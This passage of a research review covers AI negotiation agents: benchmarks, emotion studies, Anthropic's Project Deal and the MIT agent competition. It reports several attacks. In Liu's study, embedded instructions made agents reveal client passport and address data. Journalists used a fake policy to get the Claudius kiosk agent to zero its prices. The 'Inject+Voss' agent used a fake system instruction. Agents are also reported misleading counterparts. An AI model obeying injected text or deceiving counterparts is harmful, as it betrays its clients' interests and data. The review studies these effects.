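The models might have done badly because they misjudged the counterpart. Their stated beliefs about its limit, urgency and stance were imperfect. No leading model's beliefs became more accurate over ten rounds, and some became less accurate. Stance caused the most error. The ten models with published figures identified it 39% to 46% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Some families' messages reveal little about stance, but every new offer is also evidence, and the models don't seem to have used it to improve their estimates.

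Zhang and colleagues then tested how much better beliefs would be worth. They compared the average earnings of four players:

1. The model with no help.
2. The same model with the correct probabilities for the counterpart's limit, urgency and stance, updated every round.
3. The same model with the true values of all three.
4. An ideal player, which is a program that has the correct probabilities and also knows the script's rules.

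The gain from the first player to the second is the part of the shortfall due to inference, the gain from the second to the third is the part due to uncertainty, and the gain from the third to the fourth is the part due to control. If the four players earn $50, $51, $60 and $70, the total shortfall is $20, of which inference accounts for 5%, uncertainty for 45% and control for 50%.

| Model | Inference | Uncertainty | Control |
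|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 130% | −31% |
| Grok 4.20 | 18% | 82% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% | 53% | 29% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −6% | 8% | 98% |

A negative figure means that a step lowered a model's earnings or raised them above the ideal player's. Giving GPT-4o-mini the correct probabilities slightly lowered its earnings. Claude Opus 4.7 earned more than the ideal player once it knew the counterpart's true limit. This is possible because the ideal player knows only the probabilities and calculates with coarse price steps.

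The ideal player was just as uncertain about the counterpart as the models with the correct probabilities, yet it did much better. The probabilities were therefore enough to support better play, at least for a player that also knew how the script responds to offers, which the models had to guess.

They also had to turn probabilities into a sequence of bids, which takes some planning. Suppose two buyers know that a seller's limit is equally likely to be $60 or $70, and that the seller accepts any bid that reaches it. A buyer who bids $60 first and raises it to $70 only after a refusal pays $65 on average. A buyer who starts at the average limit, $65, and raises it to $70 after a refusal pays $67.50 on average, despite having the same information.

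An exact limit removes most of this difficulty because it gives the model one number to aim at. That may be why the true values helped Claude Opus 4.7 so much after the probabilities had barely helped. This result also limits how broadly we can apply Cosentino and colleagues' finding from the car sale, where models given a list of the other side's preferences didn't get better deals. Strong models can apparently exploit a hidden fact if they can work out what to bid directly from it, though GPT-4o-mini gained little even from the true values.

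The models also adapted little to their counterparts. Zhang and colleagues sorted the models into five styles, ranging from those that open far from their limit and hold firm to those that accept quickly. No model changed its style between families, even though the script's rules reward playing differently against different stances.

### What the script leaves out

TERMS-Bench measures how well models read cues, but not how well they use cues to influence others, because the script never reacts to how the model words its messages.

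The script also gives a model little reason to ask questions. Shah and colleagues found that 30% of the strategies people used in their house sale involved active listening and empathetic probing, compared with less than 5% for every model they tested. A buyer who asks why the owner is selling may learn about a new job in another city. The script contains no such background, so a model that is good at getting people to talk would gain nothing from that skill here.

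### Tests in which words can change the outcome

When two models negotiate, dialogue can affect both of them. In Shah and colleagues' tests, allowing dialogue made GPT-4o-mini concede more. But a comparison like this doesn't show whether the model conceded because of good arguments, empty pressure or a tendency to be agreeable.

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) looked more closely at whether models accept what a counterpart tells them as true. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, haggled with copies of themselves over cheap goods such as rice and soap. In each of up to six rounds, both sides sent a message and an offer at the same time. In some games, one side was given both sides' price limits, while the other was given only its own limit and the range its counterpart's could fall in.

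A judging model rated the uninformed agents' credulity from 0 to 4, where 2 means weighing claims critically and 3 means tending to trust them. The averages ranged from 2.25 to 2.69, so these agents were slightly too trusting. The informed agents were often misleading. In one game, a seller that could accept $1.29 presented $1.95 as a fair price.

Despite the misleading talk, the uninformed side got the larger share with all five models. Uninformed Claude Opus 4.7 buyers took 69% of the surplus, and the sellers who knew both limits took 28%. In about two-thirds of games, the uninformed agents opened with offers that their counterparts could not accept. The informed agents knew that a deal was possible and tended to give way. The uninformed agents' ignorance had the same effect as stubbornness, and its benefit outweighed the harm from their slight credulity.

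To find out how much the messages contributed, Miceli-Barone and colleagues removed them from GPT-5.2's games. Uninformed buyers then lost about half of their advantage, while uninformed sellers kept most of theirs. The advantage therefore came mostly from the offers, but partly from the messages. The experiment removed both sides' messages at once, so it doesn't show whether sellers had accepted lower prices because of the buyers' messages or their own.

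Messages seemed to matter more after training. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to maximize its own profit against an untrained copy. A trained buyer got much lower prices with messages, but almost none of that gain remained without them. One trained seller pushed the average price above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer lost money on average. Without messages in one version of the game, trained sellers still got high prices but closed only 2.5% of deals, down from 63%. Buyers may have agreed because of the messages, but a model trained with messages may also play badly without them.

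### Which lines work on a model

In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) compared how specific kinds of pressure affected 17 models with downloadable weights as they negotiated refunds, bills and sales for a simulated client. Each model faced the same situations against a counterpart that used several tactics, including a cooperative one for comparison. Four tactics changed only the counterpart's wording. Liu counted how often a model breached a duty to its client by accepting terms below the client's limit, acting without a required approval or revealing something confidential.

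| What the counterpart added to its messages | Change in the share of episodes with a breach |
|---|---|
| An embedded instruction to the agent | +16 points |
| A pretext for requesting private information | +4 points |
| A false deadline | +1 point |
| An invented legal or policy cap | 0 points |

The last two results are small enough to be due to chance. Classic sales-pressure lines, "this offer expires today" and "company policy won't let me go higher", had almost no effect on the models' behavior. Text that resembled an instruction had a much larger effect. In one case, a message disguised as an automated compliance check told agents to confirm the account holder's passport number and home address, and Gemma-4-12B supplied both. Depending on the model, agents followed such instructions in 5% to 57% of the episodes that contained them.

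The models also revealed their client's limit without being tricked, in 2% to 80% of episodes. In one episode, an internet provider offered a $140 credit. Gemma-4-26B-A4B asked for $165 but added that the client would file a complaint unless they agreed on at least $145, which was the client's real limit. The provider's next offers were no higher than $145, and the deal closed at that amount.

Liu's scripted counterpart, unlike Zhang and colleagues', responds to such disclosures. Once the agent reveals its limit, the counterpart offers exactly that amount and keeps to that offer. To measure the effect, Liu added a sentence to the agent's first message that revealed the limit, then compared the results with the same scenario without it. For the two models tested this way, the sentence lowered the agent's gain by about 0.30 of the surplus that a careful agent could have won. This figure counts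 only cases in which both versions ended in a deal and the agent had not already revealed the limit itself.

That is close to the worst case, because the informed agents in Miceli-Barone and colleagues' games knew the other side's limit and still failed to exploit it. A leak to a typical model would therefore probably do less harm today. Liu also tested fairly small models, most of them without extended reasoning, and used templates for the counterpart's messages. Stronger models may keep secrets better, but a live opponent may be better at extracting them.

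Negotiators can also apply pressure by pleading or being abusive. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* tests buyers against sellers that begged, insulted them or refused nearly every offer. Before it was trained to bargain, a 30-billion-parameter buyer earned an average reward of −0.017 against the begging seller and −0.158 against the insulting one. After training, it earned a positive reward against all three. Training made the buyer more robust, but measuring how much of the original loss came from the begging or insults would require a comparison with an equally demanding but polite seller.

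### The shop that gave away its stock

People can try one story after another until one works, as Wall Street Journal journalists did in late 2025. Anthropic's red team, which stress-tests its models, let an agent called Claudius run a vending kiosk in the newsroom. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*, the agent started with $1,000, could spend up to $80 at a time on its own, and took customers' requests over Slack. A second agent, Seymour Cash, supervised it as chief executive.

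Within days, Claudius had given away nearly all its stock. In the newspaper's own account, which To Vima republished, the free goods included a PlayStation 5 that staff had talked the agent into buying for "marketing purposes", and the agent also ordered a live fish. FlowingData's *AI vending machine gets tested* (2025) quotes one of the simplest tricks. The paper's director of data journalism accused Claudius of breaking a company rule, which was obviously fake, and demanded that it stop charging for goods, so the agent set every price to zero.

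An invented policy had no measurable effect in Liu's tests, so such claims evidently work only in some settings. The counterparts in those tests used the claim to defend a price, and their templates could not adapt to the agent's replies. The journalists used it to tell the agent what to do, had three weeks to keep trying, and faced an agent that could set its own prices. A claim about the rules may be most dangerous when it also instructs the agent to act.

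The experiment shows that determined people could repeatedly talk a commercial model into bad deals when its job was to make a profit. It doesn't show how often an ordinary customer would do so, because it had no comparison group and its customers were trying to break the shop for fun, which was what Anthropic wanted from a stress test.

In an earlier phase of the same project, customers on Slack had also cajoled Claudius into handing out discount codes, and it gave away items ranging from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube, according to an Anthropic report quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. For the second phase, Anthropic added the chief executive and a tool for collecting payment before ordering. The Decoder reports that discounts then fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But a supervisor that is itself a language model can be deceived by the same kind of story as the agent it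 supervises. The newsroom's shop also had a chief executive, and the journalists staged a "boardroom coup" against it.

Ordinary software is harder to manipulate through conversation. A fixed minimum price would have kept the PlayStation from being given away, whatever the journalists wrote. But such limits restrict only the actions they cover. When Liu added a software check on binding steps to one model, it removed nearly all unauthorized agreements, but the model kept revealing its client's secrets because the check did not cover its messages. Instructions meant to make the same model more careful reduced breaches but also cut its deal rate from 59% to 26%.

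## Do tone and displayed emotion change the deal?

People often concede more to an angry negotiator than to a happy one. Van Kleef, De Dreu and Manstead (2004), in *The Interpersonal Effects of Anger and Happiness in Negotiations*, had participants bargain by computer and told them how their opponent felt. They conceded more to angry opponents because they treated the emotion as a clue to the opponent's limit. An angry opponent seemed to have little room left to move, while a happy one seemed already satisfied, which gave participants less reason to offer more.

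Anger can also provoke a backlash that leaves the angry party with a worse deal, according to *The Impact of Mixed Emotions on Creativity in Negotiation*. Vaccaro and Curhan (2026), in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, cite an experiment in which anger won concessions only from counterparts with poor alternatives. They also cite conflicting results on warmth, which led to worse prices in one study but helped negotiators close deals and gain concessions in another. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to split a sum with another, and neither gets anything if the other person refuses. *Shall I Show My Emotions?* found that proposers in this game offered more to people with happy faces than to people with angry ones.

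### A tournament between written personalities

In February 2025, MIT researchers ran an international competition that tested whether warmth and toughness help agents negotiate. According to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for agents, which then negotiated with one another. All the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, so differences between them came from the instructions. The organizers also told the model to set aside any prior knowledge of negotiation and follow the entrant's advice.

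In a preliminary round, 254 agents bargained over the price of a used table. Entrants saw their results and could revise their instructions. In the final round, 197 agents negotiated a chair's price, a rental contract and a job contract. Every agent met every other agent in both roles. The rounds had 64,262 and 115,836 negotiations, and the published paper's figure of over 180,000 covers both. The preprint's figure of over 120,000 roughly matches the final round alone.

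For the table and chair, an agent's score was the difference between the price and its outside option, or zero if there was no deal. The contracts had several terms worth different numbers of points to each side, and an agent that reached no deal got 500 of a possible 3,500 points. The counterpart, also a model, then rated how fair and satisfying the negotiation had been.

To measure personality, the researchers had GPT-4.5 rate each entrant's instructions on two scales from 0 to 100: warmth (being friendly and showing empathy for the other side's needs) and dominance (being firm and pressing one's own interests). One researcher also rated a fifth of the instructions by hand, and these ratings agreed well with GPT-4.5's, with correlations of 0.78 for warmth and 0.76 for dominance.

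These ratings cover more than tone. The definition of dominance included advice on setting anchors and using outside options, which would change an agent's offers even if it worded them politely.

### Warmth helped by saving deals

The table below shows the researchers' estimates of how much more value an agent would claim if its instructions were 50 points warmer or 50 points more dominant. On average, agents claimed about $37 in the negotiation over a table, $28 for the chair, 1,634 points for the job contract and 1,900 points for the rental.

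| Negotiation | Warmer, all negotiations | Warmer, completed deals only | More dominant, all negotiations | More dominant, completed deals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | +$6 | −$6 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Chair | +$3 | No clear effect | +$3 | +$4 |
| Job contract | +112 points | −33 points | No clear effect | +28 points |
| Rental contract | +226 points | −90 points | No clear effect | No clear effect |

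Warmer agents claimed more overall because they reached more deals. In the final round, 50 extra points of warmth would raise a 70% chance of a deal to roughly 80%. When they did reach a deal, warmer agents got no better terms, and usually slightly worse ones. Closing more deals can make up for worse terms. For example, an agent that gains $50 per deal and closes six negotiations out of ten averages $30 per negotiation, while one that gains $45 per deal and closes eight averages $36.

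The figures for completed deals may slightly understate how well warm agents negotiated. These agents probably closed some deals with stubborn counterparts that colder agents lost, and the terms of those deals may have been poor.

Counterparts also rated warm agents higher, but again almost entirely because warm agents reached agreement more often. In the table negotiation, 50 extra points of warmth raised the counterpart's rating by about half a point overall, from an average of about 5, but by only about 0.02 among completed deals. A model that has just failed to get a deal tends to give a low rating, so the ratings are little evidence that a friendly tone itself improves its impression.

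Dominance helped agents claim value mainly in the chair negotiation. Together, warmth and dominance explained at most about 1% of the variation in value claimed across negotiations.

One entrant's agent, "The Art of the Deal", had instructions to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. MIT Sloan reports that its counterparts routinely walked away, which left it with little value. "Therapist 2.0" had instructions to build rapport above all, then use what it learned to get as much value as possible from the deal. It did well at both closing deals and claiming value. Curhan, one of the researchers, told Walsh that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may stay even if the other treats it badly. This fits the finding that people make concessions to angry counterparts when they have no good alternative.

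Entrants underestimated how much warmth would help. Among the 157 who took part in both rounds, the average agent became colder and more dominant in the second.

The researchers also counted features of the agents' language. Warmer instructions led to more questions, more thanks and more positive wording, and negotiations with these features were more likely to end in a deal. More dominant agents had longer conversations, which were more likely to end without a deal. These patterns don't show that politeness caused the deals. Agents may thank each other because a deal is near, and a conversation may run long because the two sides are far apart.

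The researchers also did not assign the personalities at random. An entrant who wrote warm instructions may also have told the agent to accept reasonable offers, or may have written better instructions overall. Vaccaro and Curhan propose that researchers instead set each agent's warmth and dominance directly, for example at 50 out of 100, and test every combination against every other. They warn that a rise from 60 to 70 may not mean the same as one from 70 to 80, and that different models may vary in how they express the same setting. Their design would show the effect of the instructions, but an agent told to be warm may also make softer offers, so researchers would still need to separate the effect of its words from the effect of its prices.

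### Tactics that only agents can use

Some of the strongest agents relied on tactics that people can't use or wouldn't fall for. One of them, "Inject+Voss", used prompt injection. It sent a fake system instruction telling its counterpart to list three offers, from opening to best and final, and promised that the reply would stay hidden. When the counterpart later proposed worse terms than it had listed, the agent asked, "how am I supposed to do that?", a question that the negotiation coach Chris Voss recommends.

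Inject+Voss was among the best agents at claiming value, but it ranked in the bottom 12% for the impression it made on counterparts. The organizers gave weight to both, so it did not win.

The winner, NegoMate, reasoned through its goals, how much each term mattered and its walkaway point before every negotiation. Negotiation courses teach people to do the same, but MIT Sloan notes that no person could realistically prepare that systematically for nearly 400 negotiations.

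### What happens when buyers are told to be angry

In *Deal Me Maybe*, Luca, Singh and Lepri (2026) directly instructed each buyer and each seller to show anger, fear, sadness, surprise or happiness, or gave the agent no emotional instructions. They tested all 36 pairings with five older models: GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Each model bargained with a copy of itself over 350 real products, from groceries to houses.

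In half the negotiations, the buyer could spend up to 120% of the retail price. In the other half, the buyer's budget was only 80% of the seller's cost, so no price suited both sides. A pair that made a deal whenever some price suited both sides, and only then, would have a deal rate of 50%.

| Buyer's emotion | Deal | Buyer refused | Average discount in completed deals | Average length in turns |
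|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 28.9% | 30.3% | 10.1% | 13.6 |
| None | 15.3% | 56.9% | 8.6% | 10.6 |
| Surprise | 13.1% | 55.7% | 8.0% | 12.7 |
| Sadness | 6.4% | 59.1% | 10.0% | 11.8 |
| Fear | 3.5% | 54.9% | 17.4% | 13.9 |
| Anger | 0.4% | 87.2% | Almost no deals | 6.1 |

The remaining negotiations ran out of turns. Even happy buyers fell well short of 50%, although every buyer with the larger budget could have afforded the full retail price.

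Luca and colleagues describe a trade-off where happy buyers close more deals but fearful buyers get better prices. Much of that price advantage may be because fearful buyers accepted so few deals. They closed fewer than one negotiation in 25, and a buyer who turns down nearly everything will tend to accept only very cheap offers. If a failed negotiation counts as no discount, happy buyers saved about 2.9% of the retail price on average and fearful buyers about 0.6%. Some of the fearful buyers' bargains also came from sellers that broke their own limits. With GPT-4o-mini, sellers dealing with fearful buyers sold at an average of 4% below cost.

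The effect of anger on the deal rate doesn't show that sellers reacted to it. Only the buyer could accept or refuse, so an instruction that made buyers refuse more often would lower the deal rate whatever the sellers did. The anger instruction, to "respond firmly" and "resist aggressive discount requests", makes sense for a seller, but buyers received it too.

To check whether this wording caused the results, Luca and colleagues ran a version that named the emotion without saying how to behave. Angry buyers again closed about 0.4% of negotiations and happy buyers about 29%. The odd wording therefore didn't cause the results, but a model told only to be angry may still respond by refusing more offers.

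Sellers cut their prices faster for angry buyers, by 12.7% of the average retail price per round compared with 4.5% for happy buyers. This resembles the way people concede to anger, but there are other possible explanations. Angry buyers may have made lower bids. They also left sooner, and if sellers made their largest cuts early, the average cut per round would be larger in a short negotiation. The percentages are also average concessions in dollars divided by an average price of about $1.5 million, so houses count for far more than groceries.

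The seller's emotion had a smaller effect on the deal rate, which ranged from 6% with angry sellers to 18% with surprised ones. Sellers couldn't close deals themselves, so they must have affected the buyers through their words or prices. Prices could explain much of the difference in deal rates, because surprised sellers gave an average discount of 17.5% in completed deals and angry sellers gave 7.8%.

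The same instruction affected some models much more than others. Happiness raised the deal rate from 7.7% to 34.5% for DeepSeek-R1's buyers, but only from 22.8% to 28.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash's. When buyers acted surprised, DeepSeek-R1 got an average discount of 24%, while GPT-4o-mini and Gemini got about 1%. All five models closed the most deals when the buyer was happy and very few when the buyer was angry.

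The emotions changed the language too. Angry buyers wrote relatively short messages, and sellers usually wrote more than buyers because they had to justify their prices. It is less clear whether readers would have recognized the emotions. The paper reports that seven people recognized the assigned emotion in about 72% to 86% of cases. But an appendix gives nearly identical figures for how often people agreed with the model that judged whether a buyer had accepted, refused or continued negotiating. If the figures measure agreement with that model, its error rate could be far larger than the 0.4% deal rate it recorded for angry buyers.

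### Whether models recognize anger between people

*Emotionally-Aware Agents for Dispute Resolution* (Rakshit, Hale and colleagues, 2025) examines 2,025 text disputes between people recruited online. In each dispute, one participant played a buyer who had ordered a Kobe Bryant basketball jersey for a sick nephew and received the wrong item. The other played a seller who had never advertised such a jersey. Each had posted a bad review of the other. They argued over a refund, the reviews and whether anyone should apologize, and either could walk away.

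The researchers had GPT-4o read each message along with the earlier ones and score it for six emotions and "neutral", with the scores adding up to 1. For comparison, they used T5, an older model trained to recognize emotions in tweets, which read each message alone. When one participant wrote, "I have proof, and you're not willing to look at it," T5 labelled the message as joy and GPT-4o labelled it as anger.

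GPT-4o's anger scores, averaged over a dispute, had a correlation of 0.54 with how much frustration participants said the two sides had expressed, compared with 0.29 for T5's scores. The researchers also had people rate 100 of the messages as the models had. GPT-4o and three other recent language models generally matched the average human rating better than T5 did.

The emotion scores also predicted how participants felt afterward. In a sample of 406 disputes, GPT-4o's scores explained an average of 27% of the variation in participants' ratings of the outcome, the process, the relationship and themselves, compared with 11% for T5's scores. GPT-4o's scores explained almost half the variation in buyers' ratings of the process and the relationship. In earlier research on ordinary negotiations, recognized anger explained only about 5% of the variation in satisfaction. Rakshit and colleagues attribute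 much of the difference to the stronger emotions in disputes. In their study, 19% of disputes ended without a resolution, compared with 3% of negotiations over camping supplies in an earlier dataset.

Whether a dispute was resolved is a separate question from satisfaction, and anger at the start did little to predict it. Buyers began angrier than sellers whether or not they resolved the dispute. The difference in anger appeared after the first exchange. Sellers in failed disputes answered anger with anger and both sides grew angrier, while sellers in resolved disputes stayed calm and the buyers' anger faded. Sellers who reached a resolution had also shown more compassion from the start.

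These are averages over many disputes, and Rakshit and colleagues did not test how accurately the scores would predict how a single new dispute would end. The pattern doesn't prove that an angry reply caused the failure. A seller who had already decided to refuse a refund would probably sound angrier, and the refusal alone could have ended the talks.

Recognizing anger would not by itself tell an agent how to respond. Rakshit and colleagues note that anger tends to encourage compromise when people negotiate a new deal but retaliation when they are in a dispute. An agent that had learned to sound angry because anger lowered the price of a bicycle might lose the refund in a dispute over a jersey.

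### Three explanations for the same price

Suppose an agent told to sound angry buys a bicycle for $80, and an otherwise identical agent without that instruction pays $88. The anger seems to have saved $8, but it could have done so in several ways.

The seller may have taken the buyer's angry words as a sign that the buyer's limit was low, and lowered the price to keep the sale. People did this in Van Kleef and colleagues' experiments.

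The unhappy customer's words may instead have triggered the selling model's trained tendency to be agreeable, without the model inferring anything about the customer's limit.

The instruction may also have changed the buyer's own offers. Perhaps the angry buyer opened at $55 instead of $65 and conceded more slowly. The seller might have agreed to $80 just as readily if the buyer had made the same offers politely.

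*Personalized Affective Perception via Continual Learning in Human-Agent Negotiation* (2026) describes theories in which displayed emotion affects people partly through what they infer from it and partly through how it makes them feel. A model could also give in to an unhappy customer out of trained habit, whether or not it feels anything.

Three experiments would help to tell the explanations apart.

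| Experiment | If the words inform | If the words trigger agreeableness | If the offers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the offers the same and change only the wording | Anger still lowers the price | Anger still lowers the price | No difference |
| Send the angry agent's offers without its words | No difference | No difference | The price is still lower |
| Tell the seller that the software chose the emotion at random | No difference | Anger still lowers the price | Anger still lowers the price |

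Most agent studies can't separate the three. In the MIT competition, *Deal Me Maybe*, EvoEmo and EmoDistill, the model that followed the emotional instructions also made the offers. A null result, such as the one for aggressive instructions in Anthropic's Project Deal, is equally hard to interpret, because tougher offers might gain about as much as an unpleasant tone loses.

Zhang and colleagues nearly ran the first experiment with their paired scripts, but the random draws differed. Miceli-Barone and colleagues nearly ran the second when they removed all messages from GPT-5.2's games, but those agents had no emotional instructions.

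In the third experiment, a seller might understand that the anger was random and still respond as if it were real. Researchers could reduce this problem by asking the seller to estimate the buyer's limit in every round, as Zhang and colleagues did. If angry wording lowered both the estimate and the price while the offers stayed the same, the seller probably took the words as information about the buyer's limit. If the price fell but the estimate didn't, the seller was more likely being agreeable.

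## Does a stronger agent create value or take it from a weaker one?

An agent can gain at its counterpart's expense by asking for more, holding out longer and finding better buyers, without showing anger or inventing a deadline. The person on the losing side may see nothing wrong with the deal. But a skilled agent can also find trades that a less skilled one would miss, which leaves more for both sides to share. Studies of agents trading with one another show both effects.

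### One market, run four times

In December 2025, Anthropic ran Project Deal, a week-long classified-ads market for 69 employees in its San Francisco office. It published the results in April 2026. Each participant had a $100 budget and an agent that posted listings, haggled and closed deals over Slack without checking back with them.

Four versions of the market ran at once, with the same people and the same goods. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each participant's agent had an even chance of running on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Participants didn't know how the versions differed. They carried out only the deals from one all-Opus version, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

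One of the items, a broken folding bicycle, sold for $65 when Opus was the seller and $38 when Haiku sold it to the same buyer. In the published exchange between two Opus agents, the buyer said in its first post that it could spend up to $100. The seller still asked for only about $75. The buyer pointed out the repairs the bicycle needed and offered $55, and they split the difference at $65. Opus did well here without exploiting the buyer's stated budget, the most useful information the buyer had given it.

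That $27 gap is about ten times the average gap. Anthropic compared prices for the same item across versions, using the 161 items that sold at least twice. On average, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. Each difference was about an eighth of the mean price, which was $20.05 (the median was $12).

These estimates imply that upgrades on both sides nearly cancel out. If only the seller switches from Haiku to Opus, the price rises by $2.68. If the buyer then switches too, the price falls by $2.45, leaving it 23 cents above where it started. Each side still has a reason to pay for a better agent, since its own upgrade moves the price in its favor.

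Some of the sellers' advantage may have come from their opening prices. Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, and competing buyers bid it up to $65. Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby and came down to $35. The opening prices were $20 apart, which is two-thirds of the final $30 gap. Project Deal didn't measure what the agents believed about each other, and an agent can open with a higher price without inferring anything about the buyer.

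Opus users also completed about two more deals each than Haiku users did. Better agents may create value by finding trades that would otherwise not happen, or, because each item can sell only once, they may take deals that Haiku agents would have made. The totals don't suggest a larger market. Of the 782 deals across the four versions, 186 came from the real, all-Opus one, and the other three averaged about 199. One market is too few to conclude that stronger agents trade less, and a count of deals doesn't measure how much people valued them.

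Anthropic calls the project a pilot, and its participants were volunteers from a single company who would have to meet their trading partners in person. The market was not especially competitive. No deal made by a Haiku agent was carried out, because the versions with Haiku agents were simulations. Anthropic assigned the models at random, but the agents chose their own trades. If Opus was better at picking promising deals, the price estimates may overstate how much better it bargained.

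### Why people did not notice a worse agent

After the market closed, participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 in the middle. Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku agents 4.06. They were 0.2 points more satisfied with Opus's deals on a seven-point scale, but the difference could be due to chance.

Participants also ranked the four bundles of purchases and sales that their agents had made. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed version and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus bundle and 11 preferred the Haiku one. If people had no preference, a split at least that uneven would occur about a third of the time. For the result to be statistically significant, at least 20 people would have had to prefer the same model's bundle. The survey therefore rules out an obvious difference, but people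 may still have noticed a modest one.

Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, explains that people could see the deal they got but not the one they might have had. This fits an ordinary market, where nobody reruns a sale with a different agent, but it doesn't fully explain the survey, because Anthropic showed participants the results of all four versions before they ranked them.

Another explanation is that the bundles contained different things. Someone choosing between a bundle with a board game they wanted and one with a slightly cheaper lamp will probably decide based on the items rather than the prices. Secondhand items also have no list price, so a buyer who pays $14 for something another agent would have bought for $12 has little reason to feel cheated. The loss is visible only in an average over many sales, which Anthropic calculated but a single customer can't.

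This makes unnoticed loss different from the deceptions in EvoEmo's transcripts, where anyone checking the messages could find the invented medical bills. A seller whose agent opened too low would find only polite, truthful messages in the transcript. The usual remedies, complaining or switching to another agent, require knowing that something went wrong.

### Instructions about style and instructions about stakes

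Some participants in Project Deal told their agents to be nice to colleagues, and others told them to bargain hard and start with low offers. Sellers who gave aggressive instructions got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After Anthropic accounted for the asking prices, the remaining difference of about $1 was not statistically significant. Aggressive sellers weren't significantly more likely to sell, and aggressive buyers didn't pay less.

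The agents could follow instructions about style. One employee asked for an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and his agent kept up the persona throughout the market, including when it bought the bicycle. The comparison between models is more reliable than the one between instructions, because Anthropic assigned the models at random while participants chose their own instructions. People who ask for hard bargaining may differ in what they sell and how eager they are to sell it.

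Anthropic made a fairer comparison in Project Swap, published in September 2026. Employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away, chatted with Claude about what they liked to read, and sent an agent to trade for something they would enjoy. Anthropic then reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The model again affected an agent's results more than the instructions did.

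Other evidence suggests that this depends on what the instructions contain. In the supply-contract simulations of *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, the instructions included a discount factor, which sets how much value a deal loses with each round of delay, and each side knew the other's. Discount factors accounted for 90% of the variation in the surplus split that was due to settings the researchers changed. An agent told that it loses little by waiting can refuse more offers, as bargaining theory predicts.

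A company can tell its agent any cost of delay it likes. If delay really costs the company 10% per round, it can tell the agent 2%, and the agent will hold out as if that were true. The best setting varied with the model and with whether it was buying or selling. Changing the stated cost of delay changes which offers are worth accepting, whereas telling an agent to be tough changes how it is supposed to behave. That may be why instructions mattered so much more here than in Anthropic's markets.

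### What five minutes of conversation can buy

Project Swap also measured how well the agents knew their own clients. Each participant ranked ten books, and their agent ranked the same ten after a chat of about five minutes. The agent put a pair of books in the same order as its client 61% of the time. Ten books make 45 pairs, so a typical agent got about 27 right, compared with 22 or 23 by chance.

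This result leaves 39% of pairs in the wrong order, though Anthropic reasonably calls it surprisingly good for so short a conversation. Suppose an agent holds one book and swaps it for another whenever it thinks its client would prefer the new one. If the two books are a typical pair, about four in ten of its trades will leave the client with the book they like less. In practice the figure may be lower, since agents probably make most of their mistakes on pairs of books the client likes about equally.

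According to Anthropic, the agents in Project Deal traded well but knew too little about the people they represented, which was the main reason the market fell short. A swap creates value only if each person prefers what they receive, so bargaining skill can't make up for a wrong idea of what the client wants. One agent guessed its client's taste correctly but bought him the same snowboard he already owned, and an extra question in the interview would have helped him more than a lower price.

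### Shopping agents that overpay

Anthropic's markets had a friendly setting and only two competing models. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), co-written by Jiaxin Pei of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, had agents from a wider range of models haggle over consumer goods. The negotiations were zero-sum, so any discount the buyer won reduced the seller's profit. Models with more parameters won larger discounts when buying and larger profits when selling, and GPT-3.5 was the weakest in both roles.

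According to Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025), buyers with weaker agents tended to pay about 2% more than they would have if the agents were evenly matched, while sellers with weaker agents lost up to 14% of their profit. These figures look very different partly because the first is a percentage of the price and the second is a percentage of the profit. If a shop pays $800 for a phone and normally sells it for $1,000, a buyer who overpays by 2% loses $20, and a seller who loses 14% of the $200 profit loses $28.

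*The Automated but Risky Game* finds that the seller's model affects the outcome much more than the buyer's. In Project Deal, the two effects were almost equal. Shops usually negotiate from a posted retail price, while the employees' agents in Project Deal had to decide what a broken bicycle was worth. Neither study tested whether this explains the different results.

Some buyers lost far more when their agents exceeded their budgets. One user wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone that usually cost $1,000. The agent got a discount and bought it for $900. A stronger seller didn't necessarily cause this mistake, and a spending limit in the payment software would have prevented it. Pei told Stanford HAI that he wouldn't trust an AI to negotiate his next car purchase.

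*The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) reports a similar imbalance among leading models in several negotiation games, where some consistently dominated weaker ones. It warns that large differences in skill, combined with exploitable biases, could produce predatory markets, and argues that developers can't rely on larger models alone to remove those biases. The same combination let o3 push weaker models past their own limits in Bergemann and colleagues' tournament.

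### When skill makes the total larger

In a zero-sum test, a stronger agent can only take value from a weaker one. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* is a better test of whether skill creates value, because its contracts set both a quantity, which determines how much surplus the deal creates, and a payment, which divides that surplus between buyer and seller. Only the buyer knows how strong demand is, so the seller has to learn about it from the buyer's offers.

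Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba negotiated 9,840 such contracts. They reached agreement 98.9% of the time and realized 95.4% of the largest possible surplus, before counting the cost of delay. The most capable models realized 98.9% of that surplus and the least capable 91.0%. Capability explained about two-thirds of the differences in efficiency that came from factors the researchers varied.

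The results looked much worse once delay was counted. In a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, where each side makes its best move given its beliefs and updates those beliefs correctly after every offer, players would settle in 1.25 rounds on average. The models took 2.98 rounds and lost between 21% and 34% of the possible surplus to the delay, depending on how patient the parties were.

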